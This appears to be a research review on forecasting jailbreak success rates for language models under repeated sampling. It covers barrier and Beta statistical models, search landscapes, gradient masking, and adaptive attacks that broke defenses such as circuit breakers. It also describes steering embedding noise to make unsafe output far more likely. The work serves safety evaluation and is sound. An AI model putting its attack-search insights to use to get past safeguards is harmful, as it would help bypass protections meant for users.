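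### Predicting 1,000 draws from 100

An evaluator who has only 100 draws per request can't reliably predict the results of 1,000 by putting each request's observed success rate into the formula as *q*, because a request with no successes would count as impossible to jailbreak. A request with a true *q* of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 draws, but a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

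Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the distribution of *q* across all requests instead. They assume that it is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. We can call these *a* and *b*. (Feng and colleagues call them α and β, but those letters mean something else in Biroli's model.) For large N, the assumption gives

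ASR after N draws ≈ 1 − C·N^(−*a*), with C = Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A larger *a* means that survival falls faster, although one passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.

They choose the *a* and *b* that make the observed success counts most likely, which allows for the possibility that a request had no successes only by chance. Their preferred forecast for *N* draws multiplies the measured share of requests that survive *n* draws by (*n*/*N*)^*a*. If 30% of requests survive 100 draws and *a* is 0.3, about 15% should survive 1,000.

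Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B as targets. They used two judges and three kinds of attack: random changes to letters, a model trained to write additions to the prompt, and a reasoning model that rewrites the prompt. Across the 12 combinations, Beta forecasts of the ASR at 1,000 draws, made using 100 samples per request, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the actual ASR was 92.6% according to one judge, while the Beta forecast was 89.4% and the obvious method's was 77.2%.

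The ranking of attacks also depended on the number of draws. On GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes did worse than the trained model on a single draw but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 draws, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. Feng and colleagues warn that *a* and *b* apply to one combination of requests, attack and judge, and may change if any of these does.

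A good fit at small N doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fitted Beta distributions in a similar way in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They note that the forecast can converge to the wrong value even with unlimited samples, because the true distribution of *q* may not be a Beta. They are more critical of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rates, a common way to estimate a power law. The rates at different N come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the forecasts often exceeded 100%.

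### Biroli's barrier model

Biroli proposes a different distribution and derives it from an idea in chemistry, where a higher energy barrier makes a reaction exponentially less likely. In the model, an unsafe completion has to cross two barriers, so that one variation of a request has a harm probability of

*p* = min(1, e^(−α − η/T))

T is the sampling temperature, and the minimum only stops the probability from exceeding 1.

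The barrier α is the same for every variation of a request. Because η is never negative, no variation can have a harm probability above e^(−α), which is 13.5% when α is 2.

The barrier η differs between variations. Biroli assumes that it follows an exponential distribution with rate β, so its average is 1/β and small values are the most common. If β is large, nearly all variations come close to the ceiling. A request with a small β is mostly safe because most of its variations fall far below the ceiling, but the few that come close are unusually dangerous.

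Averaging *p* over all values of η gives

*q* = e^(−α) · βT/(1 + βT)

Biroli calls −ln *q* the effective barrier, E, which equals α + ln(1 + 1/(βT)). At a temperature of 1, a request with α = 2 and β = 1 has a *q* of 6.8% and an E of 2.7, and the harm probabilities of its variations are spread evenly between 0 and 13.5%. A request with α = 2.7 and a very large β has the same *q*, but nearly all its variations have a harm probability close to 6.8%. Distinguishing the two requests requires more than one completion per variation, so Biroli sampled many completions of each variation when fitting the model.

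To describe a whole set of requests, Biroli assumes that α and ln β follow normal distributions and may be correlated. This takes two averages, two spreads and a correlation. E is then roughly normal, and survival after N draws is the average of exp(−N·e^(−E)) over requests.

A normal distribution of E contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution of *q* does, so the power-law exponent keeps rising as N grows instead of staying constant. For very large N, the exponent is approximately (ln N − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of E. It rises more slowly when the requests differ more in difficulty.

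Biroli also assumes that η comes from an extremely rugged energy landscape inside the language model's process of generating text. But the fits test only the distribution of harm probabilities, not the ruggedness. The statistical model doesn't specify which variations are neighbors, so any rearrangement of the same η values among them would fit equally well.

### How well the barrier model predicts

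Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using 400 harmful requests for two of them and 100 for the other three. Most of the variations added random noise to the embeddings. For the two models with 400 requests, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli drew 100 variations per request with 300 completions each. He then tested the forecasts on a separate run of 10,000 variations with one completion each.

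The five parameters described the results within the fitted range almost as well as separate fits for every request, which used 800 parameters. The average error in attack success rate was 3.6 percentage points with five parameters and 3.4 points with 800.

The table below covers forecasts beyond 100 variations. Biroli reports errors in the logarithm of survival. The table converts these to the typical factor by which a forecast was too high or too low, where 1 would be perfect.

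| Target and judge | Barrier model | Beta model | Fixed power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.4 |

The barrier model is more accurate in every row, but some of the gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. With Granite as the judge, the barrier and Beta models were equally accurate on Qwen2.5-3B up to about 300 draws. By then survival had fallen below one in a thousand, equivalent to less than one of the 400 requests. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence because the two forecasts separated within a few hundred draws, while some requests still survived.

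The forecasts also needed a lot of data. Biroli used 30,000 completions per request (100 variations with 300 completions each) to predict the outcome of 10,000. Feng and colleagues predicted 1,000 from 100. The test does show that 100 variations were enough to estimate *q* for most requests. The smaller and larger runs gave estimates of the effective barrier that had a correlation of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.96 for Qwen2.5-7B. If most of the unsafe output from a request's variations had come from one variation in several thousand, the smaller run would usually have missed it, and the two runs would have disagreed.

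Biroli also fitted the model to a random half of the requests and used it to predict survival in the other half. With the two stricter labels, its typical error was a factor of 1.05 to 1.16, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the Beta model. A second set of 200 requests was less informative because all the prediction methods did almost equally well. In that set, 86 or 135 requests, depending on which stricter label was used, produced no unsafe output in 1,950 draws.

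Biroli could use temperature for a different kind of test, making predictions without refitting the model. In the model, temperature changes the effect of η but not that of α. Suppose a variation has a 2% harm probability at a temperature of 1, and α is 2. Then η must be 1.9, and the harm probability should be 0.3% at a temperature of 0.5 and 3.8% at 1.5. If temperature also changed the effect of α, these probabilities would be 0.04% and 7.4%.

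Biroli ran 100 requests on Qwen2.5-3B at four new temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, using the same random variations as before. Treating α as independent of temperature made prediction errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than letting temperature affect both barriers. This supports splitting the barrier in two, at least for this model and this kind of noise.

### A changing exponent or a true crossover?

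Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that strong attacks change how survival falls. If some requests have a *q* arbitrarily close to zero, survival can follow a power law. But if an attack raises *q* above some minimum for every request, survival after many draws is approximately

C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

Here ν is the power-law exponent, and e^(−μ) is the highest chance of a safe answer on any request. (This μ is unrelated to the average barrier in Biroli's model.) If the minimum *q* is 1%, the exponential part multiplies survival by 0.90 after ten draws, 0.37 after 100 and 0.00004 after 1,000. The curve looks like a power law at first and starts to decline exponentially at around 100 draws.

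Halder and colleagues explain the minimum with a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet with random interactions between its parts. In their simplified version of language, an answer is a string of tokens that can each be +1 or −1. The prompt sets random weights on groups of tokens, and these weights determine each answer's energy. Answers with lower energy are more likely. The low-energy answers form many separate clusters, and Halder and colleagues label some of the heavier clusters unsafe.

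Text that an attacker adds to the prompt acts like a magnetic field pulling answers toward the unsafe clusters. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* treats short additions as a weak field and long ones as a strong field. Under a weak field, some prompts remain almost perfectly safe, which produces a power law. A strong field leaves even the safest prompts with some chance of an unsafe answer, which produces the exponential decline. The clusters contain answers rather than prompts, so they are not the basins of attraction that a search through prompts would encounter.

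Halder and colleagues compared models with and without added text and found the faster decline in some of them. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B clearly deviated from a power law, but a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one.

Biroli disputes both the constant exponent and the crossover. On Qwen2.5-7B, with Granite as the judge, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 draws to 0.89 at 3,000. With HarmBench it rose from 0.13 to 0.65, and the barrier model predicted a rise from 0.13 to 0.63. No single request made up more than half of the survival in this range, so one unusual request can't explain the rise. Feng and colleagues don't make this argument, but nine of their 12 forecasts were below the actual ASR, as one would expect if the exponent kept rising after the first 100 draws.

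Biroli attributes the crossover to the limited number of requests in a benchmark. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once all the others have produced unsafe output, survival depends on that request alone and falls exponentially, as in the last row of the invented example with three requests. On Qwen2.5-3B with Granite's labels, the exponential decline began after about 100 draws. Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests and found that the decline began later in larger subsets. If *q* had a true minimum, the decline would begin at roughly the same point regardless of subset size.

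That is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't settle the question for the experiments by Halder and colleagues, who used text designed to break the model's defenses instead of random noise. Such text could raise *q* for every possible request. It could also just raise *q* for the hardest request in the benchmark, which would make the exponential decline start earlier even if *q* had no minimum across all possible requests. Repeating the attack on larger and larger sets of requests could separate these explanations, but comparing the same benchmark with and without the added text can't.

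A third possible explanation is that the judge raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers to every request, every measured *q* is at least 1%, and the crossover appears even if the model is perfectly safe on some requests. This may have happened in Biroli's data, where most of what Granite flagged on the hardest requests was harmless.

Measuring the hardest requests more precisely would also help. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. An answer that the altered model gives 50 times as often counts as one-fiftieth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Applying this method to several thousand requests could show whether *q* has a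 minimum or whether there are always harder requests.

### The limits of random draws

Both *q* and the fitted barriers depend on how the evaluator varies the request. When Biroli doubled the strength of the embedding noise on Qwen2.5-3B, the median *q* rose from 0.1% to 4.5%. Increasing the noise by another 25% lowered it to 3.2%, apparently because the noise had begun to destroy the prompt's meaning. For the main experiments, Biroli set the noise separately for each model, aiming for a median *q* between 1% and 5%, so two models with a similar *q* aren't necessarily equally safe.

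Attackers who can only type text can't add noise to embeddings, so Biroli's check with character edits is closer to what they could do. In that check, normal distributions still fitted α and ln β, but with different averages and spreads. Paraphrases might behave differently, since Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without trying to break the model could change the request's harm probability by several orders of magnitude.

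An average over variations also doesn't show how dangerous the worst one is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) had a language model write up to 100,000 different queries for each of several kinds of dangerous information. It then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. Harm probability mostly meant the probability of a specific harmful answer, which takes less compute to obtain than a judge's verdict. Fitting a normal curve to transformed probabilities for all the sampled queries underestimated the highest new probability in 72% of forecasts. Extrapolating from only the ten most dangerous queries underestimated it in 34%. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous the worst variation is should therefore look at the most dangerous ones separately.

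Evaluators who keep the prompts they sample can also get some idea of which kinds elicit unsafe answers. Broadwater and Broadwater took prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in five attempts and ranked them by how similar in meaning they were to prompts that had produced one. The top tenth contained 2.4 times as many prompts that later produced an unsafe answer as a random tenth would. Prompts that elicit unsafe answers are therefore somewhat clustered by topic in that benchmark, but this doesn't show whether a series of small changes connects one such prompt to another.

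The formula also fails once an attacker learns from the results. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their forecasts for this reason, and Biroli excludes searches that improve a prompt step by step. One of Biroli's experiments suggests how much such a search might gain. Biroli trained a simple linear predictor on Qwen2.5-3B's internal activations to estimate how likely a noisy prompt was to produce unsafe output. Moving the noise slightly in the direction of higher predicted risk raised the share of completions that Granite flagged from 5.6% to 38.1%, while a move of the same size in a random direction gave 5.8%. With HarmBench as the judge, the same directed move raised the share from 0.7% to 1.8%. The new noise was exactly as probable as the original and differed from it by less than 2% of its length, which means that much more dangerous variations can lie very close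 to a typical random draw.

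## Why rare, distant and hard to find are different properties

Biroli's experiment with steered noise shows that unsafe output can be rare among random variations of a prompt even when a small, well-chosen change makes it common. Defenders therefore need to distinguish the share of harmful prompts, the number of edits from a typical prompt to the nearest harmful one, and the number of queries a search needs to find one. A prompt counts as harmful here if its harm probability exceeds a stated threshold.

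An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Each string has 100 tokens, drawn independently at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The vocabulary is split into halves, A and B, and a string is harmful if at least 74 of its tokens come from A. The probability that a random string is harmful is the same as that of getting at least 74 heads in 100 fair coin tosses, about 0.83 in a million. A typical string has 50 tokens from A, so it is 24 substitutions from the nearest harmful string.

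Now suppose the same number of harmful strings were scattered at random. Each string would then have about eight harmful neighbors on average, so nearly every string would be one substitution away from a harmful one.

The table compares two ways to search for a harmful string. The first draws strings independently. The second replaces one random token at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. We assume each query returns a string's exact score.

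| Arrangement of harmful strings | Substitutions to the nearest | Queries, independent draws | Queries, step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 1 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 74 or more tokens from A, score jumps at 74 | 24 | 1.2 million | 8 million |
| 74 or more tokens from A, score rises with each one | 24 | 1.2 million | 130 |

The share of strings that are harmful is the same in all three cases. When harmful strings are scattered, the nearest is one edit away, but finding one takes over a million queries because nothing indicates which edit to make. When the score rises gradually, the nearest harmful string is 24 edits away, yet a simple search finds one in about 130 queries.

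### A bound on the distance to the nearest harmful string

Rarity does put a limit on distance. Let D be the number of substitutions between a random string and the nearest harmful one, and let μ be the probability that a random string is itself harmful. The string has *n* tokens, drawn independently. Replacing one token changes D by at most 1, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions with this property, gives

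P(D ≤ E[D] − *t*) ≤ e^(−2*t*²/*n*)

for any positive *t*. If we set *t* equal to E[D], the left side becomes the probability that D is zero. That happens only when the string is already harmful, so this probability is μ. Rearranging gives

E[D] ≤ √(*n* ln(1/μ)/2)

If one string in a million is harmful, the average distance from a string to the nearest harmful one is at most 26 substitutions for strings of 100 tokens and 83 for strings of 1,000. This limit grows with length, but it falls from 26% to 8% as a share of the string. The inequality also implies that at least 99% of the 100-token strings are within 41 substitutions of a harmful one.

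The example with halves A and B has an average distance of 24, which almost reaches the bound, so no bound that holds for every harmful set can be much stronger. If harmful strings were a million times rarer still, at one in 10¹², the bound for 100 tokens would rise only from 26 to 37.

This result concerns random token strings, which are almost all gibberish. Words in a natural prompt depend on one another, so this form of the inequality doesn't apply to natural prompts. The harmful share of random strings could also be far below one in a million. If only one 100-token string were harmful, μ would be 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ and the bound would be 240 substitutions, which is useless because the string has only 100 tokens to replace. The nearest harmful string may also be unrelated to the original request.

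An evaluator can satisfy the independence condition by switching each feature of a prompt on or off at random. If there are 20 features and 1% of the versions are harmful, a random version is on average at most 6.8 changes from the nearest harmful one. But two random versions differ in only ten features on average, so the bound is not very informative when the list of features is short.

Even where the bound is informative, it proves only that a nearby harmful string exists. About 10¹⁵⁴ strings lie exactly 26 substitutions from any 100-token string, and the bound does not identify which of them are harmful.

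Researchers have used similar geometry to explain adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In 2019 Ford, Gilmer and colleagues linked a classifier's error rate on noisy images to the distance to its nearest error. If it misclassifies 1% of the images produced by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, then at least half of those noisy images are within 2.33σ of an error. For a color image 224 pixels square, the noise has a length of about 388σ, so the nearest error is usually less than 1% of that length away. The change in Biroli's experiment was similarly small, at less than 2% of the noise's length.

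### Many peaks can still be easy to climb

Ruggedness doesn't determine search time either. The clearest evidence comes from biology. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured how well bacteria with different variants of one gene grew in an antibiotic. They tested more than 260,000 variants, which covered nearly every combination of DNA letters at nine positions.

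The landscape that Papkou and colleagues analyzed had 514 peaks. Only 74 (14%) were high, but 76.5% of a million simulated uphill walks reached one of them. Those walks took an average of 5.6 steps. Papkou and colleagues also counted the variants from which each peak was reachable by a rising path. The median was 28 for low peaks and more than 93,000, or 69% of the landscape, for high peaks. Nearly half of all variants had rising paths to all 74 high peaks.

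These results don't mean that rugged landscapes are generally easy to climb. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the analysis on six landscapes, including the full set of variants of the same gene. Depending on the landscape, 32.4% to 96.9% of walks reached the highest 14% of peaks. They also corrected a claim that the original landscape had about as many peaks as a random one. It had 8.7% as many peaks as a landscape made by shuffling the scores of all variants, and 34.6% as many as one made by shuffling only the scores of functional variants.

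Li and Zhang found that adding randomness to the scores in artificial landscapes reduced the share of walks reaching the highest 14% of peaks from 96.3% to 26.4%. So ruggedness matters, but other features of a landscape can outweigh it. A fluorescent protein's landscape had 12.7% as many peaks as its shuffled version, and 32.4% of walks reached the top group. The full landscape of the bacterial gene was more rugged, at 43.4% by the same measure, yet 69.1% of walks reached the top group. The two landscapes also differ in size and in the number of options at each position, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ruggedness.

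In the original analysis, Papkou and colleagues removed every nonfunctional gene variant that had no functional neighbor. About 93% of the variants were nonfunctional, and this step eliminated almost half of all variants. If an evaluator likewise dropped every refused prompt whose neighbors were all refused, they would remove the areas where local search has the least guidance. The remaining landscape could look easy to climb even if most ordinary requests lay outside it.

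### A single peak can take very long to reach

A landscape without reciprocal sign epistasis or ties has only one peak, but an uphill search may still take a very long time to reach it, as Kaznatcheev argues in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019).

A climb can be long even when the landscape has only one peak. For example, eight versions of a prompt, labeled by which of three features are present (1) or absent (0), could rank in this order from lowest score to highest: 000, 100, 110, 010, 011, 111, 101, 001. Each version differs from the next by one feature. No pair of features has reciprocal sign epistasis, and 001 is the only peak. Steepest ascent reaches it from 000 in one step. A search that always chooses the smallest improvement takes seven steps and visits every version, adding and removing the first feature twice. Choosing at random among improvements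 takes 3.1 steps on average.

In *When Is Local Search Both Effective and Efficient?*, Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez note that this kind of landscape has a climb of 2ⁿ − 1 steps when there are *n* features. With 20 features, the longest climb has more than a million steps, although there is a path of at most 20 steps from every version.

Random uphill walks can also be slow, but proving this requires a more elaborate landscape. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, adapted a result from linear programming to show that on some landscapes without reciprocal sign epistasis, these walks almost always take at least e^(*c*·*n*^(1/3)) steps from a random start. The theorem doesn't give the value of the positive constant *c*, so we can't use it to predict how long a search of 20 or 100 features would take.

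Kaznatcheev also proved that some NK landscapes with K = 2 have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. In Weinberger's random NK landscapes, K = 2 gave the longest correlation lengths of the values of K tested. So a landscape with few interactions per site can be extremely slow to climb in the worst case, though randomly generated ones may be much easier.

How hard a peak is to find also depends on the type of search. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez constructed single-peaked landscapes on which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of features for steepest ascent, but only polynomially when improvements are picked at random. An evaluator who assumes that the greediest search is always the strongest could badly overestimate how hard such a landscape is to search.

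These very long climbs would be hard to follow in practice if the search estimated harm probability by sampling. That probability can't rise by more than 1 in total, so a million-step climb would raise it by at most one in a million per step on average. A few hundred sampled completions wouldn't be enough to detect most of those rises, and the slope would probably look like a plateau. Extremely long climbs are more plausible for a surrogate training loss, which an attacker with access to the model can compute almost exactly.

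### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Some defenses for image classifiers made errors harder to find without removing them. Attackers often find adversarial examples by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the classifier's loss fastest. Gradient masking occurs when a defense leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. The search then fails even though errors remain close to the original image.

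*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a major machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some of the seven used operations with no gradient, some added randomness that made each gradient estimate unreliable, and others used very long computations in which the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues adapted their search to each problem and circumvented six defenses completely and one partially, while changing the images no more than the original evaluations allowed. Four of the seven defended classifiers had 0% accuracy on the attacked images, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%.

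Masking increases the number of queries that certain searches need, but it doesn't change the share of harmful inputs or the distance to the nearest one. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that "successful ε still exist", where ε is the attacker's change to the input. An attacker can often get around masking by using another search or by finding a working input on a different model.

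Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- Random sampling finds errors that gradient search misses.
- Searches without access to the gradient do better than searches with it.
- A single step works better than many small ones.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase success.
- Search fails on some images even with no limit on the change.

Masking can occur without these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a conclusive test.

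### Does the same thing happen in language models?

Some of these signs are harder to interpret for prompts. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so any classifier should fail. But replacing an entire prompt doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that even unconstrained attacks at the time could not break models without considerable manual effort. Tokens are also discrete, so a gradient only roughly estimates the effect of swapping one token for another. Gradient search could therefore do poorly on a language model even if no defense had masked the gradients.

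Still, changing the search has repeatedly overturned claims of robustness. One defense, called circuit breakers, trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output. Its developers had reported strong resistance to searches that change the input embeddings without limit. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, adjusted the search and raised the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 80% over the original evaluation. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that three modifications were enough to reach 100% on both released models. The original evaluation had missed many harmful inputs, but this doesn't establish that the defense masked gradients, because the first search may have been poorly suited to the task. Attackers who can only type text also can't search embeddings directly.

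In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections (hidden instructions in material that a model reads). They adapted their attacks to the defenses, using gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testing. ASR exceeded 90% for most of the defenses, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. Here too, the new tests differed from the original ones in several ways, including the effort spent, so we can't tell from the results how much of the original robustness came from masked gradients.

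*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares searches more directly. It uses 200 harmful requests to test Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, and a version of it with additional safety training. Each search had at most ten steps. The table also gives the average computation per request needed to reach a 50% success rate, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Search | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, safety-trained version | Computation, Qwen3-4B | Computation, safety-trained version |
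|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token changes | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189 |
| Rewriting by another model | 98% | 75% | 31 | 45 |
| Random choice of templates | 86% | 83% | 21 | 25 |

An evaluator using only gradient search would conclude that the additional training had made the model much easier to break, while one using only rewriting would conclude the opposite. Neither result alone measures how common harmful prompts are.

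Gradient search also did far worse than the other searches on the original Qwen3-4B. This is one of the warning signs for masking, but the small number of candidates tested is a simpler explanation. Ehghaghi and colleagues evaluated 128 candidate changes at each of ten steps, or 1,280 in total. Nasr and colleagues cite 500 steps with 512 queries each as the usual setting for this method, which is 200 times as many. Gradient search also never had a higher ASR than the other two searches on any model where Ehghaghi and colleagues ran all three.

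Longer runs would show whether gradient search eventually catches up. An evaluator could also check for masking by sending both models the same random variations of each request, comparing best-of-N estimates, and then trying every prompt that worked on one model against the other. If gradient search failed on one model, but random variations and prompts from the other model worked equally well on both, the search would probably be the cause, not a lower share of harmful prompts.

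## What safety training changes

Additional safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break with one search and easier to break with another, so a defender can't infer from a single attack success rate (ASR) how the training changed the landscape. The training may have made harmful output rarer, shrunk the harmful regions, or made harmful prompts harder to reach by local search. The table describes each change in isolation and what an evaluator should see when running the same tests before and after training.

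| What training does | Independent random draws | Small changes to a known jailbreak | Uphill search from ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies every harm probability by the same factor (rarer) | Succeed less often | Score as close to the jailbreak as before, in proportion | Takes the same paths to the same prompts, which now work less often |
| Makes the edges of harmful regions safe (smaller) | Succeed less often | Fail more often, though the jailbreak itself still works | Still succeeds if a rising path leads into what remains |
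| Rearranges scores so that fewer paths rise (harder to reach) | Succeed as often as before | May change in either direction | Gets stuck more often |

Real training probably does some of each. Suppose that in the invented table of eight versions, training lowers the three versions with exactly two features (110, 101 and 011) to a harm probability of 0.01. Version 111 stays at 0.60, but all its neighbors are now nearly safe, and 100, 010 and 001 become local optima.

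This change also lowers the total harm probability from 1.10 to 0.84, and the lower total alone could explain some of the drop in success. To see how much, we can multiply every score in the original table by 0.76, which gives the same total, and compare the result with the modified table.

| | Original | Scaled copy | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm probability | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| At least one success in ten random draws | 77% | 67% | 67% |
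| Versions in the region above 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Local optima | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random uphill search from 000 reaches 111 | 58% | 58% | 0% |

After training, an evaluator who ran only the uphill search would see its success rate fall to zero, while an attacker drawing versions at random would succeed almost as often as before. The modified table lost the larger region and the rising paths, but the scaled copy kept both, so rarity can't explain the loss.

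The new barrier around 111 is also only one step wide. An attacker who gets stuck at 100, changes one feature at random and then climbs by steepest ascent reaches 111 two-thirds of the time, the same rate as before training.

### One model before and after training

Biroli fitted the barrier model to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The base version has only learned to continue text, and Alibaba trained the instruct version further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In this model, α sets the highest harm probability that any variation of a request can have, and a small β means most variations fall far below that maximum.

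The first three rows below are Biroli's fitted averages over requests. The other rows follow from these averages, assuming a request with exactly the average α and ln β and a temperature of 1.

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | 0.56 | 2.14 |
| Average ln β | +2.03 | −2.09 |
| Average effective barrier | 0.72 | 4.40 |
| Highest harm probability of any variation | 57% | 12% |
| Variations with at least half that probability | 99.5% | 8% |
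| Average harm probability | 50% | 1.3% |
| Harm probability of the median variation | 52% | 0.04% |

The highest probability is e^(−α). A variation has at least half of it when its own barrier η is below ln 2. Because η follows an exponential distribution with rate β, the share of such variations is

1 − e^(−β ln 2) = 1 − 2^(−β)

with β equal to about 7.6 for the base version and 0.12 for the instruct version.

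The average harm probability is 39 times lower in the instruct version. The lower ceiling accounts for a factor of about five, and variations falling further below it account for a factor of eight. The remaining harm is also much more concentrated, with the 8% of variations nearest the ceiling producing 54% of the unsafe completions.

If every harm probability in the base version were divided by 39, about 95% of its variations would have a harm probability above 1%, compared with 26% in the instruct version. None would be above 5%, compared with 10% in the instruct version. The dangerous share therefore shrank more than a uniform reduction would predict at the 1% threshold, but less at the 5% threshold. These shares don't show whether the dangerous variations form one connected region or many.

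Training affected some requests far more than others. According to the fitted distributions, the middle 95% of requests have average harm probabilities of 26% to 91% in the base version and 0.04% to 39% in the instruct version. The requests that are easiest to jailbreak in the instruct version are therefore about as easy as some of the harder ones in the base version.

### How far to trust the comparison

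Biroli generally set the embedding noise separately for each model, which makes many of the study's comparisons unreliable. But both versions of Qwen2.5-7B received noise of the same strength (0.038 in the study's units), so a difference in noise can't explain the contrast between them.

The gap between the base and instruct versions probably depends on the noise. Biroli repeated the fits at six noise strengths on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Lowering the noise from 0.038 to 0.024 raised the average effective barrier from 3.41 to 6.77, which makes unsafe output roughly 29 times rarer for a typical request. If the 7B instruct version reacts similarly and the base version stays near 50%, weaker noise would widen the gap well beyond a factor of 39.

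Biroli also used less data for the base version, with 100 requests and 800 completions per request, compared with 400 requests and 30,000 completions per request for the instruct version. This is enough to establish a difference between 50% and 1%, but the separate values of α and β are less certain.

I would worry more about the judge.

Only Granite labeled the base version's completions. Biroli's human audit found most of Granite's unsafe labels to be wrong, but it covered only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On the instruct version of the 7B model, switching to the HarmBench classifier raises the average effective barrier from 4.40 to 6.07, or about a fifth as much unsafe output. Nobody knows how far the base version's 50% would fall with the same switch, and a base model may well produce rambling text that a judge mislabels.

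Besides safety training, the two versions differ in everything else Alibaba did after the initial training, including teaching the model to answer questions. A model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse would be a better baseline for isolating the effect of safety training.

None of this tests local search directly, but linear predictors of the kind Biroli used to steer noise give indirect evidence. Biroli also trained one on each version of Qwen2.5-7B. On requests left out of the training data, the predictors explained 40% of the variance in log harm rates among variations of the same request for the base version and 70% for the instruct version. Sampling noise capped this at about 61% and 96%, so the predictors captured roughly two-thirds and three-quarters of what they could have.

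The instruct version's activations therefore still contain a fairly simple signal of which variations are more dangerous. Attackers who have the model's weights could try to follow it, as Biroli did when steering the noise on Qwen2.5-3B. The search may be much harder for attackers who see only the model's answers, because they don't have this signal.

### Gemma and Llama: similar averages, different shapes

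Two models can have similar average harm probabilities but very different distributions around those averages. The table shows the same calculation for Biroli's fits for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, again for a request with average values.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | 2.68 | 0.47 |
| Average ln β | +0.91 | −1.97 |
| Highest harm probability of any variation | 7% | 63% |
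| Variations with at least half that probability | 82% | 9% |
| Average harm probability | 5% | 8% |
| Harm probability of the median variation | 5% | 0.4% |
| Noise strength | 0.080 | 0.015 |

On Gemma, nearly every prompt variation carries a similar, low risk. On Llama, the typical variation is more than ten times safer than on Gemma, but a small share elicit unsafe answers more than half the time. An attacker who needs one unsafe answer would do about equally well against either model with a few random draws, but only Llama has variations that work reliably.

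Biroli points out that the developers used different training methods. Meta trained Llama with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better answer in each of a fixed set of pairs. Google trained Gemma with reinforcement learning on answers the model itself generated. The second method might lower risk more evenly, because it corrects whatever the model currently gets wrong. Biroli leaves this question open, and comparing these two models can't settle it because they differ in almost everything else.

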